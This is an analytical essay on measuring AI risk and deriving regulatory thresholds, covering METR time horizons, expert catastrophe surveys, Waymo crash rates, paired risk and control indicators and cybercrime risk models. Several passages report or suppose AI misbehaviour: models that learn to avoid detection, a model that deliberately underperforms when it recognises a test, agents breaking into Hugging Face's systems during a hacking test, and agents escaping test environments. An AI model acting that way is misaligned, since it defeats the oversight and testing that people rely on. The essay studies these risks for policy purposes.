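The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. The interval in the first row contains neither of the other two estimates, so a reader who saw only "11.3 hours (5 to 40)" would think the value was known much more precisely than it was. That interval covers chance variation in the results but not uncertainty about which results to count.

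METR called none of the three values robust. It relied on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post, though METR understood this as a check for confidential information and did not change any conclusions because of it. Publishing all three values was the right decision because a single number, though easier to quote, would have hidden the reason for distrusting it.

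Critics have broader objections. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites internal OpenAI and Google data suggesting that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than the charts imply. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

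METR has moved somewhat closer to its critics' position. The full title of its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new task set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task required models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single time horizon cannot show both the rapid gains in coding and the weaker results in judgement, so a policymaker who follows only one chart needs one that plots at least two lines.

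### Scales of human skill

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compares them with people at different career stages. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, uses cybersecurity tasks that range from novice to expert level. Models completed apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year of experience, about half the time, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task, which usually requires more than ten years of experience.

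"As good as an apprentice" is easy to picture, and anyone who hires people knows roughly what an apprentice can be trusted with. But the comparison makes readers think of one beginner, when an AI model with an apprentice's skill can run as thousands of copies around the clock.

One of the institute's experiments comes nearer to measuring marginal risk. It asked non-experts to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. Those using advanced AI models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one (interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with those using only the internet. Odds differ from probabilities, so many readers will wrongly conclude that the AI group was 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 10 percent of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 1 to 9, and multiplying by 4.7 gives a success rate of 34 percent for the AI group. If half the internet group had succeeded,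 the AI group's rate would be 82 percent. The size of the extra danger depends on the starting rate, so a public summary should give both groups' success rates.

In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) designed a set of scales for policymakers. They rate AI on nine human abilities, including language, social interaction, problem solving and handling objects. Each scale has five levels, and level 5 means performance equivalent to a human's. In the first ratings, which predate the models of 2026, leading systems were mostly at levels 2 and 3.

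A profile across nine abilities shows AI's unevenness better than a single score does, and it suits decisions about schools or training, but it is a poor guide to danger. A system could become very good at attacking computer networks while staying at level 2 in handling objects and social interaction, and the average reader would see little change in the profile.

### What "very low" and "low" leave out

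Anthropic also rates the risk from misalignment, in which a model harms people by pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. It rated this risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for its successor, Opus 5.5. Readers can tell from these ratings that the risk rose, but not whether it doubled or grew a hundredfold.

Readers will supply their own numbers for "very low", as they do with the climate panel's probability words. Someone who takes it to mean one in three would be far more alarmed than Anthropic intends, and someone who takes it to mean one in a billion far more relaxed. If the company believes the evidence cannot support a number, it could at least publish an upper bound, such as "we would be surprised if this exceeded 1 in 1,000", or describe what finding would change a model's rating from one word to the next.

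### Counting incidents

Incident databases record harm that has happened or nearly happened. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, collects reports from the public and the press, and its editors group reports about the same event. An OECD monitor automatically searches news articles for incidents. Stanford's AI Index used the AI Incident Database to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56 percent more than in 2023.

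That increase could mean that AI became more dangerous, that more people used it, or that journalists became more interested in it. The count is per year and doesn't adjust for other measures of exposure, such as how much people use AI. If use doubled over the same period, incidents per use fell. A total also counts minor and serious events equally. A chatbot that misstates an airline's refund policy adds one incident, and so does a break-in like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

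AI incident databases miss harm that nobody notices, attributes to AI or wants to publicise. A bank that loses money to a cloned voice may never learn that AI produced the voice. Some of the most informative failures occur inside companies' own laboratories, and the companies hold the records of most failures there.

A falling count of misbehaviour incidents could even be bad news. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch more serious misbehaviour. If later models misbehaved much less openly, METR might become more worried, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. Nuclear inspectors have a similar difficulty with a plant whose indicators are always green, although a physical fault such as a corroding reactor lid can't learn to avoid detection as a model might.

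Money lost to crime is easier to add up. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about double the 2022 figure, but its total doesn't separate out AI's contribution. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts' median forecast of the losses reported in 2031 was $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The $24 billion gap is an estimate of marginal risk, with slow progress as the baseline.

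### Four meanings of "catastrophe"

The cybercrime question was part of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel also estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among members of the public. Panelists most often expected such an event to result from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

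The same survey asked about a much larger event, in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years because of AI. If progress up to 2030 is rapid, the median expert gives this a 1 percent chance by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. If progress is slow, the figures are 0.08, 1 and 2 percent.

The other large survey used a different definition. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland questioned 272 experts with the Delphi method, in which participants see a summary of the group's answers and can revise their own. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 18 of 24 kinds of risk had at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if nobody took further precautions. With practical, cost-effective precautions, five still exceeded 10 percent and all 24 exceeded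 5 percent.

| Question | What has to happen | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, major harm event | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | To the end of 2050 | 62 percent |
| LEAP, global catastrophe | More than 10 percent of people die, about 800 million | To 2100, with rapid progress | 10 percent |
| MIT-led Delphi study | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a collapse of democracy or privacy on a similar scale | 2025 to 2030 | 21.5 percent for the highest-rated risk |
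| 2023 survey of AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent loss of human power | No end date | 5 percent |

The first three answers are probabilities of events whose minimum death tolls differ by a factor of 16 million, but a newspaper could use "catastrophe" in a headline for any of them. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened its account of the Delphi study with a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions". The full definition, which appeared further down, also counts a purely financial loss of $100 billion.

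The two surveys also disagree, and their different definitions make the disagreement worse. LEAP's experts thought that if the smaller event happened at all, it had a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying 62 percent by a quarter gives about 15 percent by that year. The Delphi experts gave dangerous capabilities alone a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even though the Delphi definition requires 20,000 times as many deaths where deaths are the harm.

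The two results differ partly because the Delphi study counted losses of privacy and democracy, which LEAP's question left out. It also reported means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while LEAP reported medians. The format may have mattered too. According to MIT FutureTech, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert with no idea who spread the points evenly would have put 20 on "catastrophic", close to the highest average in the study. The experts did rank some risks well below others, but because the form may have affected the percentages, the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages themselves.

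Nobody can combine the 24 results into one chance of catastrophe without knowing how much the risks overlap. If 18 risks of 10 percent each were independent, the chance of at least one occurring would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 percent. But "dangerous capabilities" and "cyberattacks, weapon development and mass harm" overlap heavily, so the total could be much lower.

The MIT page adds that most established frameworks would consider a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". This is clearly true if the catastrophe is a million deaths, because the chance is about 2 percent a year, 100 times the British limit for an accident that kills 50. It is less clear for a financial loss of $100 billion, because the limits regulators have set for nuclear power, aviation and industry concern deaths.

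### Sixty-two percent beside a British limit

LEAP's smaller event can be compared with that limit because both use 50 deaths. From mid-2026 to the end of 2050 is about 24.5 years. If the yearly chance *p* is constant, then (1 − *p*)^24.5 = 0.38, which gives *p* = 3.9 percent. The experts' estimates of timing fit a constant rate fairly well. Assuming the event happens, they put the chance that it happens by 2031 at one in four and by 2035 at one in two, which implies a yearly chance of between 3 and 5 percent throughout the period.

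The British criterion for an industrial site is one in 5,000 a year, or 0.02 percent. The forecast is about 200 times higher.

That ratio is much too rough to show that AI exceeds the limit 200 times over. The British figure applies to one site, while the forecast covers every AI system in the world for a generation. Two hundred chemical plants, each exactly at the limit, would together have about a 4 percent chance each year of a 50-death accident, yet HSE would not consider any of them over the limit. A limit for all AI would have to be a national or global total, which British regulators never set for industry.

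The forecast also includes events that cost $100 billion and kill nobody, as well as deaths from military systems, which may be intentional. The two numbers come from different kinds of evidence. Engineers estimate a chemical plant's risk from the failure rates of valves and tanks, while the 62 percent is the middle of a range of opinions. The comparison shows only that experts think a harmful event large enough for British regulators to take seriously at a single plant is more likely than not, and that no authority has decided what yearly chance of it is tolerable.

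### Disputes over extinction probabilities

Estimates of the chance of extinction, often called "p(doom)", are the hardest figures to interpret. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99 percent alongside Yann LeCun's view that the chance is effectively zero. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he approached, and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool and thinks people can switch off a system that misbehaves, while the other expects advanced systems to develop drives such as self-preservation. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with the ideas of safety researchers. Field thinks this shows a need to explain those ideas better, though people who find a subject unconvincing also tend to read less about it.

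Estimates of AI risk can change quickly, which makes them a weak basis for a limit that has to last for years. At a public event at Harvard in March 2026, 89 people estimated the chance of extinction or permanent loss of human power before and after about an hour of talk and discussion. The median rose from around 50 percent to around 70 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of the 15 people who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered theirs. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so the levels of their estimates are poor evidence of the public's views.

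One essay rejects all such estimates because no method for making them has been validated. Breakthrough Journal objects to the event being estimated, arguing that human extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety. It cites a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions, but a regulator who asked only about extinction would record it as posing no risk. The article calls for analysts to trace specific routes to disaster, such as a criminal using AI to build a weapon.

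Forecasters can accept that point, and LEAP's questions partly address it, since one concerns 50 deaths and another concerns 10 percent of humanity. Asking about separate scenarios also makes part of the disagreement easier to resolve. The median expert's estimate for the century rises from 2 percent under slow progress to 10 percent under rapid progress, so two people who seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is may actually disagree about how fast it will progress, and new evidence on that arrives every month.

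They answer the complaint about validation by pointing out that some forecasts can be checked soon. The panel's median forecast for reported cybercrime losses in 2026 is $25 billion under slow progress and $31 billion under rapid progress, and the FBI will publish the real figure. This only works if the questions are worded strictly. LEAP asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Many readers would have counted this, but the institute didn't because the models had already been released.

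Forecasting well over short periods doesn't show that someone can predict an unprecedented event. If the experts are right about the 50-death event, there is still about an 85 percent chance that none will occur by the end of 2031, so five years without one would barely test their estimate. The forecasters' remaining argument is that refusing to give a number doesn't remove the need for one. A government that permits a technology has acted as if the risk were low enough, and a stated estimate at least lets other people dispute it. That is a good reason to publish the estimates with their range and definitions, but not to treat 5 percent as a measurement.

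### Crash rates of self-driving cars

Risk can be measured much more directly for self-driving cars, because there are enough crashes to count. Waymo, the American robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, publishes its crashes per million miles alongside an estimate for human drivers in the same cities. In 2025, Waymo's researchers reported that its cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver and, compared with the human benchmark, had 85 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death and 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians.

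This indicator specifies the harm, counts it per mile and compares it with human driving, which is familiar to nearly every reader. It also has weaknesses. The company analyses its own record, though it publishes the underlying data. Police never hear about many minor crashes by human drivers, so the researchers have to estimate how many there are. And the cars drove mainly on city streets in places with mild weather, so the result may not hold on a snowy motorway.

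Even this record is short for judging deaths. Americans have about one crash death per 100 million miles, so average human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles. In 2016, the RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to calculate that a self-driving fleet would need to travel 275 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95 percent confident that it was no worse than human drivers. This is because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of getting that far without a death.

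Estimating a self-driving car's death rate to within 20 percent requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers. A manufacturer that changes its software every few months may never drive one version that far. Serious injuries are much more common than deaths, so they serve as a surrogate indicator. This doesn't work if the software avoids ordinary collisions but still has a rare, lethal fault.

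The comparison with human drivers doesn't settle how safe self-driving cars should be. In a survey in China that Peng Liu and colleagues published in 2019, people's answers implied that self-driving cars should be four to five times as safe as cars with human drivers. Waymo's 85 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes makes its cars six to seven times as safe by that measure, which would meet the standard. It will take many more miles to establish whether they would meet it for deaths, which people probably care about most.

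Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The phrase comes from the offence of careless driving, so courts and driving examiners already have experience with it. This standard is stricter than the average in accident statistics, which include drivers who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone.

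But nobody keeps crash statistics for careful and competent drivers. Excluding drink-driving, which accounts for roughly a sixth of road deaths in Britain, would give one limit, and excluding speeding and distraction as well would give a considerably lower one. The Act leaves that choice open, and until someone makes it, a manufacturer can know its own crash rate precisely without knowing whether it meets the standard.

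## Deriving AI indicator thresholds from a tolerated level of harm

Regulators can compare the crash record of self-driving cars with a limit. Collecting a similar record for AI-assisted bioterrorism would mean letting attacks happen, so a limit on that kind of harm is useful only if someone can translate it into something testers can measure before a company releases a model. American nuclear regulators did this when they used core-damage frequency as a proxy for the risk of death to people living near a plant. Researchers have proposed ways to do the same for AI, and one group has tried it for cybercrime.

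### From tolerated harm to a capability threshold

Under Koessler and colleagues' proposal, a regulator or company first sets a limit on how much more likely a particular harm may become. It then builds a risk model, which describes how an AI system's capabilities could lead to that harm and estimates how likely each step is. Finally, it uses the model to find the level of capability at which the increase in likelihood would exceed the limit. That level becomes the threshold at which the developer has to add safeguards.

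Suppose the limit is a rise of one percentage point in the yearly chance that criminals shut down a regional power grid (all the numbers are invented). Twenty groups try each year, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of success without AI, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 2 percent. An AI system that finds flaws in the grid's software raises each group's chance to 0.13 percent and the total to 2.6 percent, a rise within the limit. A system that also writes working attacks raises each group's chance to 0.3 percent and the total to 5.8 percent, a rise well over the limit. The capability threshold is therefore the ability to write working attacks. But if only five groups were trying, the same system would raise the total by just under one point and stay within the limit, so the threshold also depends on the number of groups, which can't be learned by testing the AI system alone.

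The method also measures risks from different fields in the same unit. A company that sets its thresholds for biology and hacking separately may tolerate far more expected deaths from one than from the other without noticing.

Koessler and colleagues nevertheless want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds but not determine them. Such estimates are uncertain because there are few past incidents to learn from and researchers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about who wants to attack and which targets are weak. A score on a hacking test is much less uncertain than a risk estimate.

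If an estimate exceeded the limit, a company might have to run more thorough tests, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. The company would also consider expert judgement and general principles of safe design, such as having several independent safeguards. It could keep a capability threshold that seemed to allow too much risk if the capability had large benefits or there were good reasons to distrust the estimate. That exception is sensible while estimates are poor, but a company can usually find a reason to distrust an estimate it dislikes, so somebody outside the company should have to agree to the exception.

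Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the estimation among separate assessors to make it harder for a company to push its estimates below the limit. For a biological attack, one assessor would estimate how much AI helps people come up with the idea, and others would estimate how much it helps them acquire, multiply, prepare and release the agent. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily tell what figure would keep the total below the limit.

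### Pairing a risk indicator with a control indicator

A capability threshold specifies when a developer should add safeguards but not how strong they have to be. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) addresses this by pairing two indicators. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable sign of how much risk a model poses, such as its score on a hacking test. A key control indicator (KCI) measures how well the safeguards work, such as the refusal rate OpenAI published for Astra. Once the KRI reaches a set value, the KCI has to reach a set value of its own. If it can't, the developer stops development until it can.

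The KRI and KCI thresholds both depend on the risk tolerance, Campos and colleagues' term for an acceptance threshold, which they prefer to state as a yearly probability of a given amount of damage. Any two of these three values determine the third. If the tolerance stays the same, a more capable model needs stronger safeguards. If the safeguards can't be improved, the tolerance determines how capable a model may become. Campos and colleagues think developers are usually in this position because they have few safeguards against the worst risks. A company that has chosen a capability threshold and a level of safeguards has also chosen a tolerance, even if it has never calculated it.

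Campos and colleagues give an example, which they describe as fictional, using Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. If a model solves 60 percent of them, the developer must protect it from theft to a specified security level, to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20 percent in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 to 60 percent by October. A developer that had adopted the rule would have had a few months to improve its security. This is why Campos and colleagues want companies to set the thresholds and prepare the safeguards before training a model.

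KCIs cover three kinds of safeguard. Containment makes a model hard to steal and keeps it from escaping if it acts on its own. Deployment controls limit misuse, and a developer could measure them by counting the conversations each month in which users bypass them. Assurance processes are supposed to provide evidence that a model capable of great harm won't cause it. The method requires them for the most dangerous models, but according to Campos and colleagues, nobody had demonstrated one that gave strong guarantees for a large language model as of early 2025.

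Campos and colleagues compare the tolerance to a budget that a developer divides among capabilities. A company that wants to build a better programming assistant might allot more of it to cyber risk and less to everything else. American regulators of space launches came to allow a similar trade-off. They used to limit the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast to 30 in a million each, but later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. The total hardly changed, but an operator could now accept more risk from debris if it reduced the risk from gas.

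### An invented example

Suppose ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is expected to cause $40 million of damage a year in some country. If criminals could freely use a new AI model, the expected damage would be $160 million a year. Suppose also that the government tolerates up to $100 million a year.

Safeguards stop a share *s* of AI-assisted attempts. A criminal whom they block falls back to attacking without AI, so the safeguards can remove only the $120 million that AI adds. In millions of dollars, the requirement is

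40 + (1 − *s*) × 120 ≤ 100,

which means that *s* must be at least one half. If blocked criminals gave up altogether, the expected damage would be 160 × (1 − *s*), and stopping 37.5 percent of attempts would be enough. What people do after a refusal therefore affects how strong the safeguards have to be, and a developer can't learn this from testing the safeguards.

The same equation works in each direction.

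| What is fixed | What follows |
|---|---|
| Tolerance of $100 million; $160 million of damage without safeguards | Safeguards must stop 50 percent of AI-assisted attempts |
| Tolerance of $100 million; safeguards that stop 80 percent | A model could be capable enough to cause $340 million of damage without safeguards |
| $160 million of damage without safeguards; safeguards that stop 25 percent | The developer is accepting $130 million of damage |

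In the second row, the KRI threshold would be the test score at which the risk model predicts $340 million.

Stopping half of the attempted attacks is also harder than refusing half of the requests, because criminals can retry. If each criminal makes ten independent tries, a model has to refuse 93 percent of the requests to stop half of the criminals. That is slightly higher than Astra's refusal rate in OpenAI's tests.

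### Nine models of cybercrime

The $40 million and $160 million would have to come from a risk model. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate such figures for nine kinds of cyberattack. They combined types of attacker, target and method, and kept the combinations that had been common, seemed realistic and could benefit from AI. Many of them work at SaferAI, the research organisation that also produced the framework with paired indicators.

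| Attack | Attacker | Expected damage with the best AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud by email | Lone amateur | Higher (the largest relative rise) |
| Data theft using bought passwords | One to three people | Higher |
| Stealing passwords to sell | One to three people | Higher |
| Flooding a company's website with traffic | Crime group of about ten | Higher |
| Ransomware against a small firm | Crime group of about ten | Higher |
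| Ransomware against a large firm | Crime group of about ten | Lower |
| Sabotage of a small utility or plant | Leading state hackers | Higher |
| Sabotage of a large utility or plant | Leading state hackers | Higher |
| Espionage | The most capable states | Lower |

For each attack, the researchers first estimated a baseline, the damage if attackers got no useful help from AI. They multiplied four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. For ransomware against small firms, they assumed 10 groups making 200 attempts each, a 6.4 percent chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per successful attack. That gives 128 successful attacks and $102 million of damage a year.

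The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, from breaking in to locking the files, because an attacker has to complete them all. The researchers took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking tactics. For example, they assigned a 90 percent chance to collecting the victim's files and 80 percent to locking them. The damage consists of $650,000 to restore the firm's systems and an average of $165,000 in ransom across all victims, since they assumed that 30 percent pay an average ransom of $550,000.

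These inputs come from surveys and security companies that often contradict one another, so the researchers checked whether the result was plausible. The result implies that each group collects about $2.1 million a year. If all ransomware criminals earned at that rate, they would take about $600 million a year in total, which is not far from the $813 million the analysis firm Chainalysis estimated for 2024.

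They then asked how AI would change each factor. They used two tests, Cybench and BountyBench, as KRIs. BountyBench is based on 40 real software flaws. They chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each test. Cybersecurity experts imagined an AI system that could solve a given task and everything easier, and estimated factors such as how many groups would attack and how often they would try. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts could revise their answers after a group discussion.

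With ten factors and five tasks, each expert had to make 50 estimates for a single kind of attack. The researchers approached 43 experts, and the nine who agreed to take part covered only ransomware against small firms. For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to give estimates as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

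A simulation combined the experts' estimates. In each of 100,000 runs, a computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's range, and multiplied the values. The results form a range of estimates for yearly damage.

### Two estimates of the same attack

That range is very wide. The table gives the language model's estimates for ransomware against small firms, assuming criminals have unrestricted use of the best AI of October 2025. The two columns give the lower and upper ends of a range containing 90% of the simulated values.

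| Factor | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 4 | 58 | 16 |
| Attempts per group in a year | 71 | 588 | 8 |
| Chance of success | 0.4 percent | 15 percent | 34 |
| Recovery cost per attack | $280,000 | $1.8 million | 7 |
| Total yearly damage | $8.8 million | $1.75 billion | 200 |

Multiplying all the low values together, and then all the high values, would produce a range whose upper end is about 30,000 times its lower end. The simulated range is narrower because a single run seldom draws an extreme value for every factor.

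The most likely total is $103 million, almost the same as the baseline. Murray and colleagues still report a rise because they compare averages, and a few very expensive outcomes raise the average. For an AI system that could solve all the tasks in both tests, the range becomes $30 million to $2.9 billion. A limit of $100 million falls inside both ranges, so a government using that limit couldn't tell from them whether either system was acceptable. It would have to decide whether to compare the limit with the average, as the NRC does for reactors, or with a value near the top of the range. That choice is part of setting the acceptance threshold because it determines how much of the uncertainty the public bears.

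The human experts expected far more harm than the language model did. Their estimates of the chance that a step succeeds differed from the language model's by 6 percent on average, but the language model's figures for the numbers of groups and attempts and the size of the damage were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps multiply, so the rise in total damage that the humans expected could be more than ten times the language model's. The eight results that rely on the language model alone may therefore be serious underestimates.

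Two of those eight show AI making attacks less damaging, which may be partly an error of the method. The language model's stated reasoning was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But its ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which removed some of the most expensive outcomes and lowered the average even where its best guess had hardly changed.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and present them as a starting point for criticism. The numbers are hard to validate because crime statistics rarely show whether a criminal used AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the general method, describes a check that will become possible with time. If a risk model predicts ten times the damage and the yearly figures don't change, its builders will know to look for a mistake.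 A company's promise to watch for a "significant" increase can't be tested this way because it includes no number to compare with the yearly figures.

### Where the estimates are weakest

Some of the experts' answers are hard to explain. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently having ignored it, and another gave the same estimate for every task, regardless of difficulty. More seriously, the experts' estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage varied most for the hardest tasks. A threshold is supposed to give warning before AI systems can do those tasks, so regulators most need the estimates that are least reliable. Publishing the estimates at least shows whether two experts disagree about how many criminals there are or about what AI can do for them.

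A risk model also leaves out any attack that its builders overlooked or excluded. The nine scenarios favour attacks that have happened before, and the method can't easily handle new ones. For example, amateurs don't currently attack uranium-processing plants, so the baseline number of attackers is zero. Multiplying that baseline still gives zero, even if AI makes such attacks possible. The nine models also count only financial losses, although an attack on a hospital or a power station can kill people. Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that most organisations still don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

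Some omissions make the risk look larger. The nine models assume that attackers can get past all of an AI company's safeguards and that defenders don't respond, for example by using AI to fix flaws faster. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI sooner than defenders. Even if that is right, this reason weakens over time, and a threshold based on these models could eventually be too strict.

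A KRI also stops tracking increases in danger once a model solves every task in the underlying test, as Astra did on ExploitBench. Moving the risk model to a harder test then requires new expert estimates, which take weeks or months. Some links between tests and harms are also weak. Murray and colleagues found no suitable test of how well AI deceives people by email, which is the main step in invoice fraud. They linked the size of ransom payments to Cybench because it includes encryption puzzles, but they acknowledge that the two probably have little to do with each other.

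All of this assumes that a model's test score reflects what it can do in use. Caputo and colleagues point out that a test gives only a lower bound, since testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do. Campos and colleagues want testers to try at least as hard as a determined criminal would. Extra effort helps reveal abilities that testers overlooked, but it may not help if a model recognises a test and performs worse on purpose. In the invented example, if such a model's score led the risk model to predict $100 million of damage when the true figure was $160 million, the government would conclude that no safeguards were necessary. A model that behaved better in tests than in use would also make the KCI unreliable. The safety margin that a regulator adds for ordinary errors would not cover an error that grows as models become more capable.

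### When nobody can justify a number

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, objects that frameworks of this kind require more confidence than anyone can justify. To use one, a developer must believe that it knows the main routes to disaster, that its probabilities are roughly right and that its tests reveal what a model can do. Engineers can defend such beliefs about a chemical plant, which follows known physics and can't look for ways around its own safety valves. If they are unfounded for an AI system more capable than its testers, the resulting figure would be worse than an imprecise estimate, because a company could treat it as permission to proceed without having shown that the risk is acceptable.

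Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, accept much of this diagnosis. Nuclear engineers combine the failure rates of pumps and valves, but a neural network has no comparable parts. Wisakanto and colleagues liken assessing AI risk to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They still use numbers, but an assessor chooses a probability band spanning a factor of about ten, such as between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, and writes down every assumption behind the choice. The bands avoid false precision, and the written assumptions let a critic see which one would overturn the result if it were wrong. The method doesn't help if the true probability is several bands away for a reason that nobody wrote down.

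Caputo and colleagues, the group that met in Oxford, would use numbers only where the evidence supports them. They think cyberattacks qualify because companies and governments already record incidents, but loss of control over an AI system does not because the possible outcomes vary too widely to estimate their severity. For such risks, they suggest tiers based on scenarios, with the full scenario as the top tier and partial versions of it as the lower ones. In an illustration that is not the group's own, the lowest tier for loss of control might be an AI agent that ignores instructions during a test, the next an agent that breaks out of its test environment, and the highest an agent that nobody can switch off. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 would have reached the middle tier, and a developer could have decided its response in advance without estimating any probability.

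Scenario tiers don't require anyone to claim to know a probability, and such claims are part of what MIRI objects to. But the tiers work only if someone imagines the right scenario and a partial version of it happens first, leaving time to act. A system that caused no trouble until it was beyond control would go from below the lowest tier to the highest at once. Where even scenarios fail, Caputo and colleagues would fall back on tiers based on capabilities alone, which is roughly what companies already use. So for the gravest risks, it may be impossible at present to derive indicator thresholds from a tolerated level of harm, and regulators have to decide what to permit without that derivation. MIRI's argument is a strong reason not to treat a low estimate as proof of safety in those cases, but a weaker reason to stop estimating the cost of ransomware, where errors can be checked against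 the next year's losses.

### Adding up the risk from several developers

Even a perfect risk model for one company would not show whether the public faces a tolerable risk, because people are exposed to every company's models. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems. Caputo and colleagues make the same point about companies' safety policies, which each cover one company's models while society bears the risk from all of them.

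In the invented example, the government tolerates $60 million of damage on top of the $40 million that would happen anyway. If five companies each treated the $60 million as their own allowance, and their models helped different criminals, total damage could reach $340 million without any company breaking the limit. British safety regulators use site boundaries to group industrial units, but AI companies share no such boundary, so a government would have to divide the allowance among them or require each to apply for a share before releasing a model.

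Adding up the companies' figures can also overstate the total. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models and the same criminals would use either. Either model alone would raise the damage from $40 million to $160 million, and so would both together, because a criminal who has one gains nothing from the other. To find the total, an analyst has to estimate the damage with all the available models in use. Murray and colleagues do this by assuming that attackers have the best AI available at the time, whichever company made it.

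Each company can also use this overlap as an excuse. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit should at least require a model to have caused the harm, in the legal sense that the harm would not have happened without it. If either model were withdrawn, the criminals would switch to the other and the damage would stay the same. By this test, neither model causes any of the damage, although withdrawing both would prevent $120 million of it a year.

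Safeguards have the same problem. The finding that they must stop half of the AI-assisted attempts assumed that blocked criminals would go back to unaided attacks. If a rival offers an equally good model with no safeguards, the criminals will use that model instead, and the damage will remain $160 million however many requests the careful company refuses. That company can reasonably say that its safeguards make no difference, and other companies considering dropping theirs can say the same.

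For risks that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer a limit on marginal risk, the amount that AI adds. They warn that the baseline needs a clear definition, because a company could choose one that already includes its rivals' models. Suppose no new model may add more than $20 million to the expected yearly damage from the models already on sale. Companies take turns releasing slightly better models, each of which adds $15 million. Four releases raise the yearly damage from $40 million to the tolerated $100 million, and four more raise it to $160 million, even though every company has followed the rule and none has had to report the total.

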